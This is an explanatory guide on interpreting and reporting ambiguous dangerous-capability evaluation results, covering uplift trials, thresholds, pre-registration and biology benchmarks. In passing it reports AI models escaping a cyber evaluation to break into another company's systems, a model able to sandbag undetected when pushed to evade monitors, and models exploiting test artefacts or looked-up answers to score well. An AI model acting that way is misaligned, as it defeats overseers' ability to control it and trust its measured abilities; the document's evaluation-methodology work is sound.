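# Reporting standards for ambiguous evaluation results on dangerous AI capabilities

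## Dangerous-capability evaluations and why their results can be ambiguous

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company tests its models, counts harm as severe if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

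In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Answering hard virology questions doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. The evaluator therefore has to specify the harm, who would attempt it, and what they could already do without the model. The same model may greatly help a novice but add very little to a state weapons programme.

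Developers run most of these tests themselves. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run their own, as do independent groups such as METR, which examines how well models work without supervision, and SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics. Outside scrutiny is uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model reports that METR checked the company's judgement on automated AI research. For chemical and biological risks, the external *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found no third-party assessment that Anthropic had disclosed.

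### From a score to a decision

Developers tie their tests to capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or restrict a model. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, when it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It then needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, safeguards must be in place even during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two similar thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

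OpenAI's procedure starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. Staff compile the results for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The group weighs all the evidence it has, including how sound the tests were, rather than applying a formula to the scores. Company leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation.

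The public sees this process mainly through the model report, also called a system card or model card, in which a developer publishes its tests of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, gives the model's score on each biology test and the threshold for comparison. A few more terms recur in such reports:

- Uplift is how much better people do a task with the AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. In one Anthropic trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one group planned a bioweapon acquisition with basic internet resources, another also had Claude without its safeguards, and graders scored both groups' plans.
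- A proxy is a safer or easier task measured in place of the harmful one. OpenAI uses 322 written questions about failed virology experiments as a proxy for skill at the bench.
- A rule-out test is one on which a low score is good evidence that the dangerous ability is absent, while a high score settles little. OpenAI has a task of this kind in which the model predicts how mutations change the working of a well-studied human protein; this is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly here probably cannot do the harder thing.
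- A rule-in test is one on which a high score is good evidence that the ability is present. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company describes experts setting Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where the model found unknown flaws and built working attacks from them.

### Why evaluators cannot test the harmful act

An end-to-end test, in which volunteers try to make a working biological weapon, would be highly unethical, as the LessWrong essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out. All the evidence in biology is therefore proxy evidence about knowledge, planning and performance on parts of the job. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps from malicious intention to release as an idea, biological data, a live agent, culture and testing, and dispersal. Early studies of language models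 looked almost entirely at access to information and planning, leaving much of this process unexamined.

The LessWrong essay also argues that an evaluator needs evidence covering nearly the whole path to weapons development to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, but only one missing or doubtful step to conclude that it has not. Evaluators can always treat proxy evidence as suggestive but insufficient, which tilts findings towards "not crossed" even when everyone acts in good faith. The argument is more persuasive about findings than about safeguards, since the essay notes that Anthropic added protections for an earlier model, Mythos 5, despite judging that it fell short of CB-2.

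Cybersecurity is different because the whole operation is digital. An evaluator can put a real browser in an isolated environment and watch an attack succeed or fail, which comes close to testing the harmful act itself. Such tests can be dangerous. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. OpenAI notes that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so nobody can study the problem fully in the open. Most of the examples here come from biology because it has a large published literature and many public tests, nearly all of which stop short of testing the harmful act itself.

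### Where the ambiguity comes from

An evaluation result is ambiguous when it is consistent with a model either having or lacking a dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity" when explaining a revision of its safety policy. Its models pass most of the quick tests it can run, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high. An extensive laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it ended.

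The word "ambiguous" tells a reader little about what to do next, because several quite separate faults can produce it.

Sometimes results are ambiguous because there is too little data. The Anthropic planning trial had groups of eight to ten people. Suppose three of ten participants succeed without a model and five of ten succeed with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, meaning the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, then runs from about 22 percentage points worse to about 62 points better, which is consistent with both a useless model and a very dangerous one. Expert judgement is also less reliable when it comes from only a few people. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that just three experts had given feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons.

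More data does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers, among other things, whether evaluators have ruled out rival explanations such as memorisation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives the example of a model that recognises a benchmark and looks up the answer key, so its score partly reflects skill at web research. OpenAI found a subtler problem in a protein test where the model had to pick out the proteins that truly bind to a target, without knowing how many there were. Some interim versions of Astra worked out that there was only one because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for that reason.

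A model may also be more capable than its results show. Results depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training used to bring out a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can prove that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. In its example, now old, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in the original benchmark, and 71% at the first attempt once other researchers gave it better tools. Refusals also make scores ambiguous. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%, but 90% if every refusal counts as correct. OpenAI used the higher figure as a cautious upper bound, but the scores do not show where between the two the model's real ability lies. Deliberate underperformance, known as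 sandbagging, is even harder to rule out. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without detection. Readers often cannot check any of this; *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found detailed lists of elicitation conditions underdeveloped in every report it examined.

Even a clean measurement has to be compared with a threshold, and the threshold may be unclear. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold refers to the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but the policy does not quantify "significantly". The company acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. A numerical cut-off is clearer, but the number still has to be justified. For three new tests of Critical biological ability, OpenAI calls the choice of threshold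 "difficult" and bases its provisional numbers largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Those numbers make it easy to tell whether a model passed the test, but how they relate to the ability to design a pathogen remains a matter of opinion.

Studies can also seem to conflict. CSIS cites one in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people using only the internet. It cites another, with 153 participants in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle real biological material), that found no significant effect on completing the work. Both findings can be right, because writing a protocol and carrying it out are different tasks. Astra's results were mixed within a single model report. It exceeded the indicative threshold on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge but scored 45% on the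 fourth, below the 54% threshold, even with refusals counted as successes.

Experts also interpret the same result differently. OpenAI said its biology tests showed that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on most of the tests, and *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* took those scores to suggest that the dangerous ability was already there. OpenAI had not explained what result would have changed its mind. Test scores can't resolve some other disagreements. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio sees a stark difference between searching for scattered pieces of information and getting them all in one answer, while Steph Batalis of Georgetown University stresses that having the skill to make a weapon does not imply wanting to use one. No large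 AI-enabled attack has happened that could settle the point.

Each of these faults needs its own remedy, and its own sentence in the report. The wording below is illustrative.

| Source of ambiguity | What would reduce it | What the report could say |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | More participants, or several trials pooled | "With ten people per group, we cannot distinguish no effect from a large one." |
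| Test measures the wrong thing | A different test; repeating this one will not help | "Some answers were available online, so the score may reflect searching and not skill." |
| Ability not fully shown | Better tools, a larger computing budget, a version of the model that does not refuse | "The model refused a quarter of the questions; its true score could be anywhere from 63% to 90%." |
| Threshold too vague | A sharper definition from whoever owns the policy | "Our policy does not define 'significant' help, and our answer depends on the definition." |
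| Studies conflict | A comparison of what each study measured, then a test of the step where they part | "The model improved written plans. We found no clear effect on laboratory work." |
| Experts disagree | A record of each reading and of the assumption behind it | "Two of five reviewers think the model has crossed the threshold. They give more weight to written knowledge." |

### Two errors, and who pays for them

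Someone still has to act on an ambiguous result, and they may declare a danger that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

A false alarm first harms the developer and its customers. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse, and warned users that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Astra did turn out to have the ability in question, but the checks would have disrupted users' work in the same way if it had not. Anthropic likewise accepts that its cyber safeguards for the general release of its model will block some benign requests. A false alarm can also damage the developer's credibility. Anthropic says its uncertainty about thresholds has already left it with a weak case when it urges other companies and governments to act, and a false alarm would presumably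 weaken that case further.

The harm from a missed danger falls mostly on people outside the company, who had no part in the decision and may never have used the model. It is also harder to undo than the harm from a false alarm, because a developer can relax an unnecessary safeguard but nobody can recall a capability once it has spread online. The company that interprets an ambiguous result feels the effects of a false alarm promptly but bears only a fraction of the harm from a miss. That is a good reason to decide in advance what results will mean and to let outsiders check them.

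In several prominent cases, developers have nonetheless chosen caution. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help novices develop a weapon. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls. Less than four weeks later, expert testing had confirmed that Astra had this ability. The model's High rating in biology is still precautionary. OpenAI treats Astra as if it had crossed the threshold because the evidence cannot show that it has not, and adds that further laboratory studies may change the conclusion. The two ratings look alike in a summary table, although the cyber rating is based on attacks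 that the model carried out and the biology rating on a risk that nobody has been able to rule out.

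## Deciding before the test what each result would mean

An evaluator who sees the scores before deciding what they mean can nearly always find a reassuring interpretation. They can dismiss a model's win over virologists on a quiz by calling the quiz too easy, yet accept its failure on a planning task as conclusive. Deciding beforehand what each result would mean removes most of this freedom. The evaluator starts with the harm and the person who might cause it, states the threat as a claim that a test could refute, decides how large an effect would matter, and sets bounds for ruling the danger out or in. The last step, and the easiest to omit, is to set a rule for results that fall between the bounds.

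### From a harm to a claim

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it focused on biological attacks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It assumed the attacker was a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. It also fixed the baseline as what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023.

A fixed baseline matters because models improve in small steps. If testers compare each model only with its predecessor, every step can look harmless even when the total increase in risk is large. Anthropic faced this problem with a set of questions on unusual genetic engineering, for which it had no passing score. It treated a result similar to the previous model's as only weak evidence of safety, because gradual changes can cross a threshold unnoticed.

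Next, the evaluator states a claim that a trial could show to be false, such as "Novices with the model write plans that score less than twice as high as those of novices with only the internet." "The model is safe" is too vague to test. The evaluator also has to decide who carries the burden of proof. Most of the tests on Opus 4 were rule-out tests, since rule-in tests are harder to build and usually need human trials. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the model was released, the company had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, adding stronger safeguards while checking that the model had not also reached the next one. This rule fully determines what to do when the overall judgement on a model is unclear, but it does not specify how to interpret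 any single test.

### How large an effect, and which bounds

Evaluators have to base the smallest effect that matters on how much real-world risk is tolerable, which the test can't measure. Suppose 20 people a year would attempt an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success in a year is then about 0.2%, and a model that made each attempt five times likelier to succeed would raise it to about 1%. Whether that risk is tolerable is a policy question, and the evaluator needs an answer before choosing a fivefold increase, or any other figure, as the threshold. Statistical significance can't provide that answer, because a large enough trial will detect a trivial effect and a small trial can miss a dangerous one. It is also uncertain how test scores relate to real attacks. Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to connect them and acknowledges that it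 is unsure of the relationship.

With a single cut-off, the evaluator has to answer yes or no even when the evidence supports neither. Two bounds allow a third answer, "we do not know". On a pair of long virology tasks, Anthropic counted a score below 50% as ruling the danger out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Anything in between required more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both between the bounds. Anthropic correctly said that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in threshold, but did not add that it was also above the rule-out threshold. The company did have other evidence that Sonnet 4 was weaker, and it planned further testing, though it did not expect the results to change its decision. "More evaluation" is a poor instruction unless the plan also names the test, the deadline and the safeguards that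 apply in the meantime.

A bound also means little until the evaluator has fixed how many attempts the model gets. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* describes a Google DeepMind test of AI research ability on which the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. On its genetic engineering questions, Anthropic reported an average of 0.45 for Opus 4, but 0.81 if it took the best of 30 answers to each question. It preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 was right. This reason is sensible, and the evaluator should include it in the plan written before the test.

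### The Claude Opus 4 uplift trial

Anthropic's bioweapon planning trial shows how much depends on these choices. It compared a small group that had only internet access with groups that also had Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days. Those with Claude could use its extended reasoning and research tools but received no tips on using them. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

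Anthropic said that uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The group with only internet access averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Uplift was therefore 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant made critical errors.

Opus 4 passed under those bounds, since 2.53 is less than 2.8. But Anthropic judged the result close enough that it could not rule out the threshold, and released the model with stronger protections. This caution makes statistical sense, given that Anthropic attached a margin of 13 percentage points to each of the two averages. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6 times, well past the bound. If Anthropic had applied the bound to the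 top of the interval instead of the average, the rule would have led to the decision Anthropic made. Outsiders know that 1.70 was low enough and 2.53 was not, but they have to guess what cutoff Anthropic used in practice.

The upper bound, five times the control group's score, may be impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found it unclear where the thresholds came from. They also noted that five times the control group's 25% is 125%, which nobody can score if the scale stops at 100%, and Anthropic had not said where it stops. The company's alternative trigger was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which would require a score of 105% if it means a gap of 80 percentage points.

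The trouble comes from setting a ratio before knowing the baseline. On a scale that ends at 100%, the largest possible uplift is 100 divided by the control group's score, which is ten times if that group scores 10%, four times at 25%, and only two and a half times at 40%. Once the control group scores 36% or more, even perfect plans from the AI group would come in under 2.8, so the trial could only find acceptable risk. Strong control groups do occur. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which all eight people, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on basic protocols. An evaluator can guard against this by piloting the control condition first, or by stating the bound as a score the assisted group would have to reach.

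Anthropic defends its bounds as conservative because it kept a similar threshold even though uplift on a written plan is weak evidence of real-world uplift. A written plan leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. This explains why Anthropic did not loosen the bounds, but not how it chose them. Ho and Berg still thought the extra protections were largely justified, because the tests as a whole left the risk plausible.

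### Pre-registration

Pre-registration means filing a dated study plan, before collecting any data, where the researchers cannot quietly alter it. Medical researchers do this routinely for clinical trials. The plan specifies the participants, the primary outcome, the analysis and the decision rule, so readers can later compare the published study with the plan.

Deciding in advance what each result would mean limits reinterpretation, because the same data usually support several analyses. In the Opus 4 trial, a researcher could reasonably compare the groups' averages as a ratio or as a difference, count critical errors, or look only at the best plan in each group. Someone who chooses among these after seeing the data will tend, even in good faith, to choose the one that fits what they expected, and the reader cannot tell that this happened. The scoring rubric may also change. Deloitte updated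 its rubric between rounds of testing, and under the new version the uplift for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53 times. Scoring both rounds on one rubric keeps the figures comparable, but a reader would still want to know which version the bounds were set for. Anthropic does not mention a registered plan in its account of the trial.

Researchers who pre-register can still change their minds, as long as they do so openly. Anthropic tested models on six computational biology tasks, with lower and upper bounds that outside partners had helped choose. The models scored clearly below the rule-out bar on four tasks, but on the other two, a good share of the answers exceeded the lower bound. During the runs, the testers noticed that models could score very highly on some tasks by finding published results instead of doing the analysis, and Anthropic concluded that the models were still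 far from the threshold. That may well have been right, but the testers found this explanation during the same runs that produced the high scores, and it made those scores less worrying. A registered plan could have committed them to replacing any task whose answers could be looked up and running it again before drawing a conclusion.

The same discipline applies to retiring a test. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Anthropic said in its reporting on Sonnet 3.7 that one set of laboratory questions was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It then used the set again for the Claude 4 models without mentioning that earlier judgment.

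### Yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), which assessed 18 models, attaches an action to each outcome. If a model is in the green zone, the developer can release it routinely and keep monitoring it. If it crosses the "yellow line", an early warning, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control the release. If it crosses the "red line", the developer should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk.

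The institute also explained how it derived its numbers. On two tests of finding faults in laboratory protocols, human experts had error rates of 61.6% and 21.0%. The average, 41.3%, became the yellow line, so a model that makes fewer errors than that has entered the yellow zone. A second line is harder to interpret because it is based on an average of scores for hazardous biological knowledge and rates of refusal. A model could learn much more and stay on the safe side by refusing more often. The combined score may be a fair measure of a finished product, but it is a poor measure of what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

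However, the institute proposed these lines in the same document as the results, and called them preliminary. The leading models' error rates were already close to 41.3%, even though the testers had done little elicitation. Shanghai AI Lab concluded that it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk, and that a firmer conclusion would need detailed threat modelling. The scheme has no zone for a model that might be yellow. The researchers suggested that current models may warrant stronger safeguards, but did not make this a rule.

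Their cybersecurity findings have the same gap. Every model stayed on the safe side of both yellow lines, and the summary reports no crossings. But in the detailed discussion, the researchers write that they cannot rule out a crossing, and they recommend extra safeguards for models near the line.

### What would change a developer's mind

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* mainly criticizes developers for publishing scores and a conclusion without saying which scores would have changed that conclusion. Its main example is OpenAI's report on o3. The model matched or beat the human experts on three of four biology tests and came close to saturating the other. If those scores are compatible with "not yet dangerous", readers need to know which scores would not be. OpenAI did not say, so its conclusion could have stayed the same whatever the results were. It also did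 not explain how it judged uplift from the test scores.

The essay makes similar criticisms of other reports. OpenAI said that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon, but gave no cut-off and no human scores for comparison. Anthropic published more thresholds than either, and the essay calls two of them absurd: the one in the uplift trial, and one for a set of 33 questions about bioweapons. The threshold for the questions was matching or beating experts on more than 80% of them. Both Claude 4 models beat the experts on 17, which Anthropic described as well below the level of concern. Yet a model that beats experts on half the questions has something close to expert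 knowledge, and Anthropic was testing for the danger that a model could give novices such knowledge.

One reader commented on the essay that very high thresholds are reasonable because current tests require neither long memory nor learning on the job, and these account for much of the gap between test scores and real usefulness. This is a reasonable argument for setting a high threshold, but it does not explain why a developer would leave the threshold unstated.

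Developers can better defend withholding details on security grounds. A detailed threshold, published next to a score, could show an attacker which parts of the work a model handles well. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results for this reason, but gives its complete assessment to its outside testing partners. For nuclear weapons, even the company receives only high-level results from the US government agency that runs the tests. Ho and Berg accept part of this argument but doubt that it covers everything developers leave out, such as the range of a scoring scale or the identity of the testers, which would be of little use to an attacker.

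A developer that needs to keep its plan secret can still fix it in advance. It can lodge the full text with an outside reviewer, or publish a digital fingerprint of the file and later show that the text has not changed. Anthropic's current policy partly provides for this kind of outside check. The company commits to disclosing the existence of each redaction in its public risk reports, and asks any external reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were reasonable. At a minimum, it commits to a full external review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. It will also arrange a review, public or private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves the choice of reviewers, asks for one.

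Developers also argue that nobody can write good bounds for abilities not yet seen. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Such experience is a good reason to revise the bounds between rounds of tests, but a weaker reason to start a round without any.

### Thresholds in current frameworks

Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. Early versions of its policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic replaced that structure in February 2026. Under Version 3.4, it asks whether a developer can make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and it reports its own view of whether its models have crossed each threshold.

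For known weapons, the wording is still "significantly help", but Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections, so an unclear result changes little in practice. The threshold for novel weapons is more specific. The model would have to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists throughout the work, from design to dissemination, for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. A model that could replace the specialist for only half of that work would be hard to classify.

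Two of the other thresholds are worded to account for uncertainty. The threshold for AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work is met when serious sabotage is "plausible". One of the two routes to the automated research threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Under this wording, the threshold is met if evaluators cannot rule the danger out. Thresholds also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated ones for automated research and novel weapons, so a test plan should name the version of the policy it relies on.

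When results are unclear, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper testing instead of ruling either way, but the company must still decide which safeguards apply during that testing. For GPT-6 Astra, it did so by giving the model a precautionary High rating in biology. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its 2025 framework added alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach one of these levels before the next round of tests. These alerts give intermediate results a name and a purpose, provided the company also says how it will respond to them.

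### A worked example

In an invented example, an evaluator plans a trial with 20 novices in each group and a rubric that runs from 0 to 100. In a pilot, people with only the internet averaged about 30. The evaluator works out from the threat model that the smallest gain that would matter is 15 points. The danger counts as ruled out if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gain lies below 15 points. For the danger to count as ruled in, the whole interval must lie above 30 points, a higher threshold because writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out.

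| Gain with the model (95% interval) | Conclusion it permits | Action agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points (−4 to 12) | The model does not improve novices' plans by an amount that matters. The trial does not cover laboratory work or later models. | Keep the current safeguards. Repeat the trial when a notably more capable model is ready. |
| 19 points (11 to 27) | The trial neither rules the danger out nor establishes it. | Apply the stronger safeguards now. Start a larger trial within a month and report by a fixed date. Relax the safeguards only if that trial rules the danger out. |
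| 42 points (34 to 50) | The model gives novices substantial help with planning. | Apply the stronger safeguards before release. Begin tests for the next threshold. |

The stronger safeguards in the middle row start immediately because a follow-up trial can take so long that a more powerful model arrives before it ends, as happened with the laboratory study that Anthropic supported. Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator should also check that the trial could realistically produce the result in each row. With nine people per group and the same spread of scores, the interval would extend about 12 points either side of the average instead of 8, and only an average gain below 3 points could rule out the danger.

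## Interpreting benchmark scores and other proxy tests

After setting the bounds, an evaluator usually compares benchmark scores with them first. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed method of marking. Benchmarks are cheap to run and make models easy to compare, but nearly all those in biology are proxies, so a score alone is not enough to establish that a model is dangerous. The evaluator also has to show that the score is accurate and that the skill it measures would help someone do harm.

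### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Fifty-seven virologists helped develop its 322 questions, many of them based on problems in their own experiments, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that accompanied the test. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The questions cover methods that could be used for good or harm but leave out explicitly hazardous material.

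Thirty-six virologists, answering questions in their own specialities with internet access, averaged about 22%, while the best recent models score near 61%. The models' advantage is large, but all-or-nothing marking makes the experts look less knowledgeable than they are, because they get credit for a question only if they judge every statement in it correctly. If every question had five statements, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would score 22%, and a model that judged just under 91% correctly would score 61%.

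An argument from this score to real harm has several steps, each with its own assumption.

| Step | What it assumes | How well VCT supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects performance on questions of this kind | There are enough questions, correctly marked | Fairly well, with a margin of about 5 points |
| That performance reflects skill at troubleshooting | The model has not memorised answers or exploited the wording | Fairly well; scores are almost the same on a version designed to resist shortcuts |
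| The skill becomes help for a user | The user can describe the problem, gets an answer and can act on it | Barely; experts wrote the descriptions |
| Help with single problems becomes a finished process | Written advice can make up for missing practice, materials and equipment | Not tested |
| The finished process leads to harm | A capable person wants to cause harm, avoids detection and succeeds in releasing the agent | Not tested |

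The AI Frontiers commentary spends little time on the last three. In the first results, OpenAI's o3 outscored 95% of the experts, and the commentary concluded that public access to such models raises biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because skills once limited to a few hundred top virologists could reach hundreds of millions of people. This equates correct answers with a virologist's skill. But virologists who average 22% on the test run working laboratories. They can repeat a failed experiment, ask a colleague or notice that something looks wrong, and they have had years of practice. A model can outscore them without giving a novice any of these advantages.

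A model that beats experts on the VCT can often diagnose a well-described laboratory problem, including some whose answers are hard to find online. OpenAI suspects that troubleshooting and unwritten practical knowledge are among the main obstacles for novices, so a high VCT score removes one reason to think a model is harmless. Human trials can test whether novices are able to use that help, and laboratory studies can test whether it carries over to physical lab work.

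### Which biology benchmarks are informative

Ho and Berg compared the three public biology benchmarks that developers reported most often in mid-2025. They found VCT much more informative than the other two because it targets practical knowledge relevant to creating animal pathogens. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and Ho and Berg compared many of them to a science quiz. Its designers intended it partly for research on making models forget such knowledge. LAB-Bench tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its ProtocolQA section presents published laboratory protocols with errors added, but an attacker could look up the correct versions.

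Models had nearly saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench by then. Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is very ambiguous. The tests are therefore useful for ruling out risk, but only until every leading model scores well on them.

The format of a question also affects the score. According to AI Frontiers, o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, about the same as the average expert. OpenAI uses a harder version, for which it rewrote 108 of the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones. The much newer GPT-6 Astra scored 41% on these, or 45% with refusals counted as correct, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54%. People and models both do much worse when they have to find the fault in a protocol without a list of options, as someone working in a lab has to.

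Context has a similar effect. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose suitable software for biological tasks. Many scored at or near 80% when the question named a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when they had to work out the function from a realistic research scenario. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did noticeably worse.

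Construct validity therefore needs several checks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes whether the tasks cover the subject, whether scores predict behaviour outside the test, and whether scores correlate with those of related tests but not with those of unrelated ones. Many safety benchmarks do poorly on this last check. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks often correlate more strongly with tests of general capability than with one another. The research institute Ai2 similarly found that WMDP scores depend more on general reasoning than on safety. A higher WMDP score may mean only that the new model is more capable overall, though a more capable model may also be more dangerous.

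Newer proxies are closer to real research, but their results are harder to interpret. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms and recover from mistakes. The simulated laboratory was more advanced and better resourced than one most attackers could assemble, and OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for the test. In another new test, the model has to predict the results of unpublished experiments. There are only 21 results to predict, so a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way.

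### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a good example of plainly reporting a mixed result. SecureBio tested the model before its November 2026 release and published the report on December 2. The model scored about 61% on both VCT and VCT-v2, a revision more resistant to shortcuts. Both scores were roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra's. It improved modestly on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens seen as potential weapons. It did worse on a molecular biology test and on World-Class Biology, a test of knowledge that only a few specialists have. SecureBio described these as mixed changes "rather than a distinct step change".

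| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | about 54% | 57.8% | about 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% | up modestly |
| World-Class Biology | about 68% | 59.2% | down |

The phrase "no distinct step change" describes the difference between models, so it gives no reassurance about how capable they already are. GPT-6.2 Astra scores far above the median expert on all of SecureBio's knowledge tests, as its predecessors did. A developer that quoted only this phrase could make a highly capable model sound harmless. A headline about a record VCT score, on the other hand, would leave out the two tests on which the model got worse.

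Scores are also comparable only when the models took the same test under the same conditions. The 59.2% for GPT-6 Astra was originally 61.6%. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected the score because the model had been able to search the web during the test and the models it was compared with had not. Scores on another SecureBio test, in which an agent has to rebuild published biological AI tools, could instead hide an improvement. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* put that model at 82% of the original tools' performance. The GPT-6 Astra system card gives 83% for a version of Astra, which looks like almost no progress, but Sol scored 69% on the same six tasks.

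### Whether a three-point gain is real

Even then, part of the difference may be due to chance. The standard error of a proportion p on n questions is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a score of 61% on 322 questions, this is 2.7 percentage points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 5.3 points. The earlier model's score has a similar margin, and treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of about 7.6 points on the difference. The three-point gain is compatible with anything from a loss of nearly 5 points to a gain of more than 10.

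SecureBio's own chart is a second reason for caution. It shows four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, built on the same underlying model with different safeguards, scoring between about 59% and 62%. The spread among these variants is as large as the gain over the previous model.

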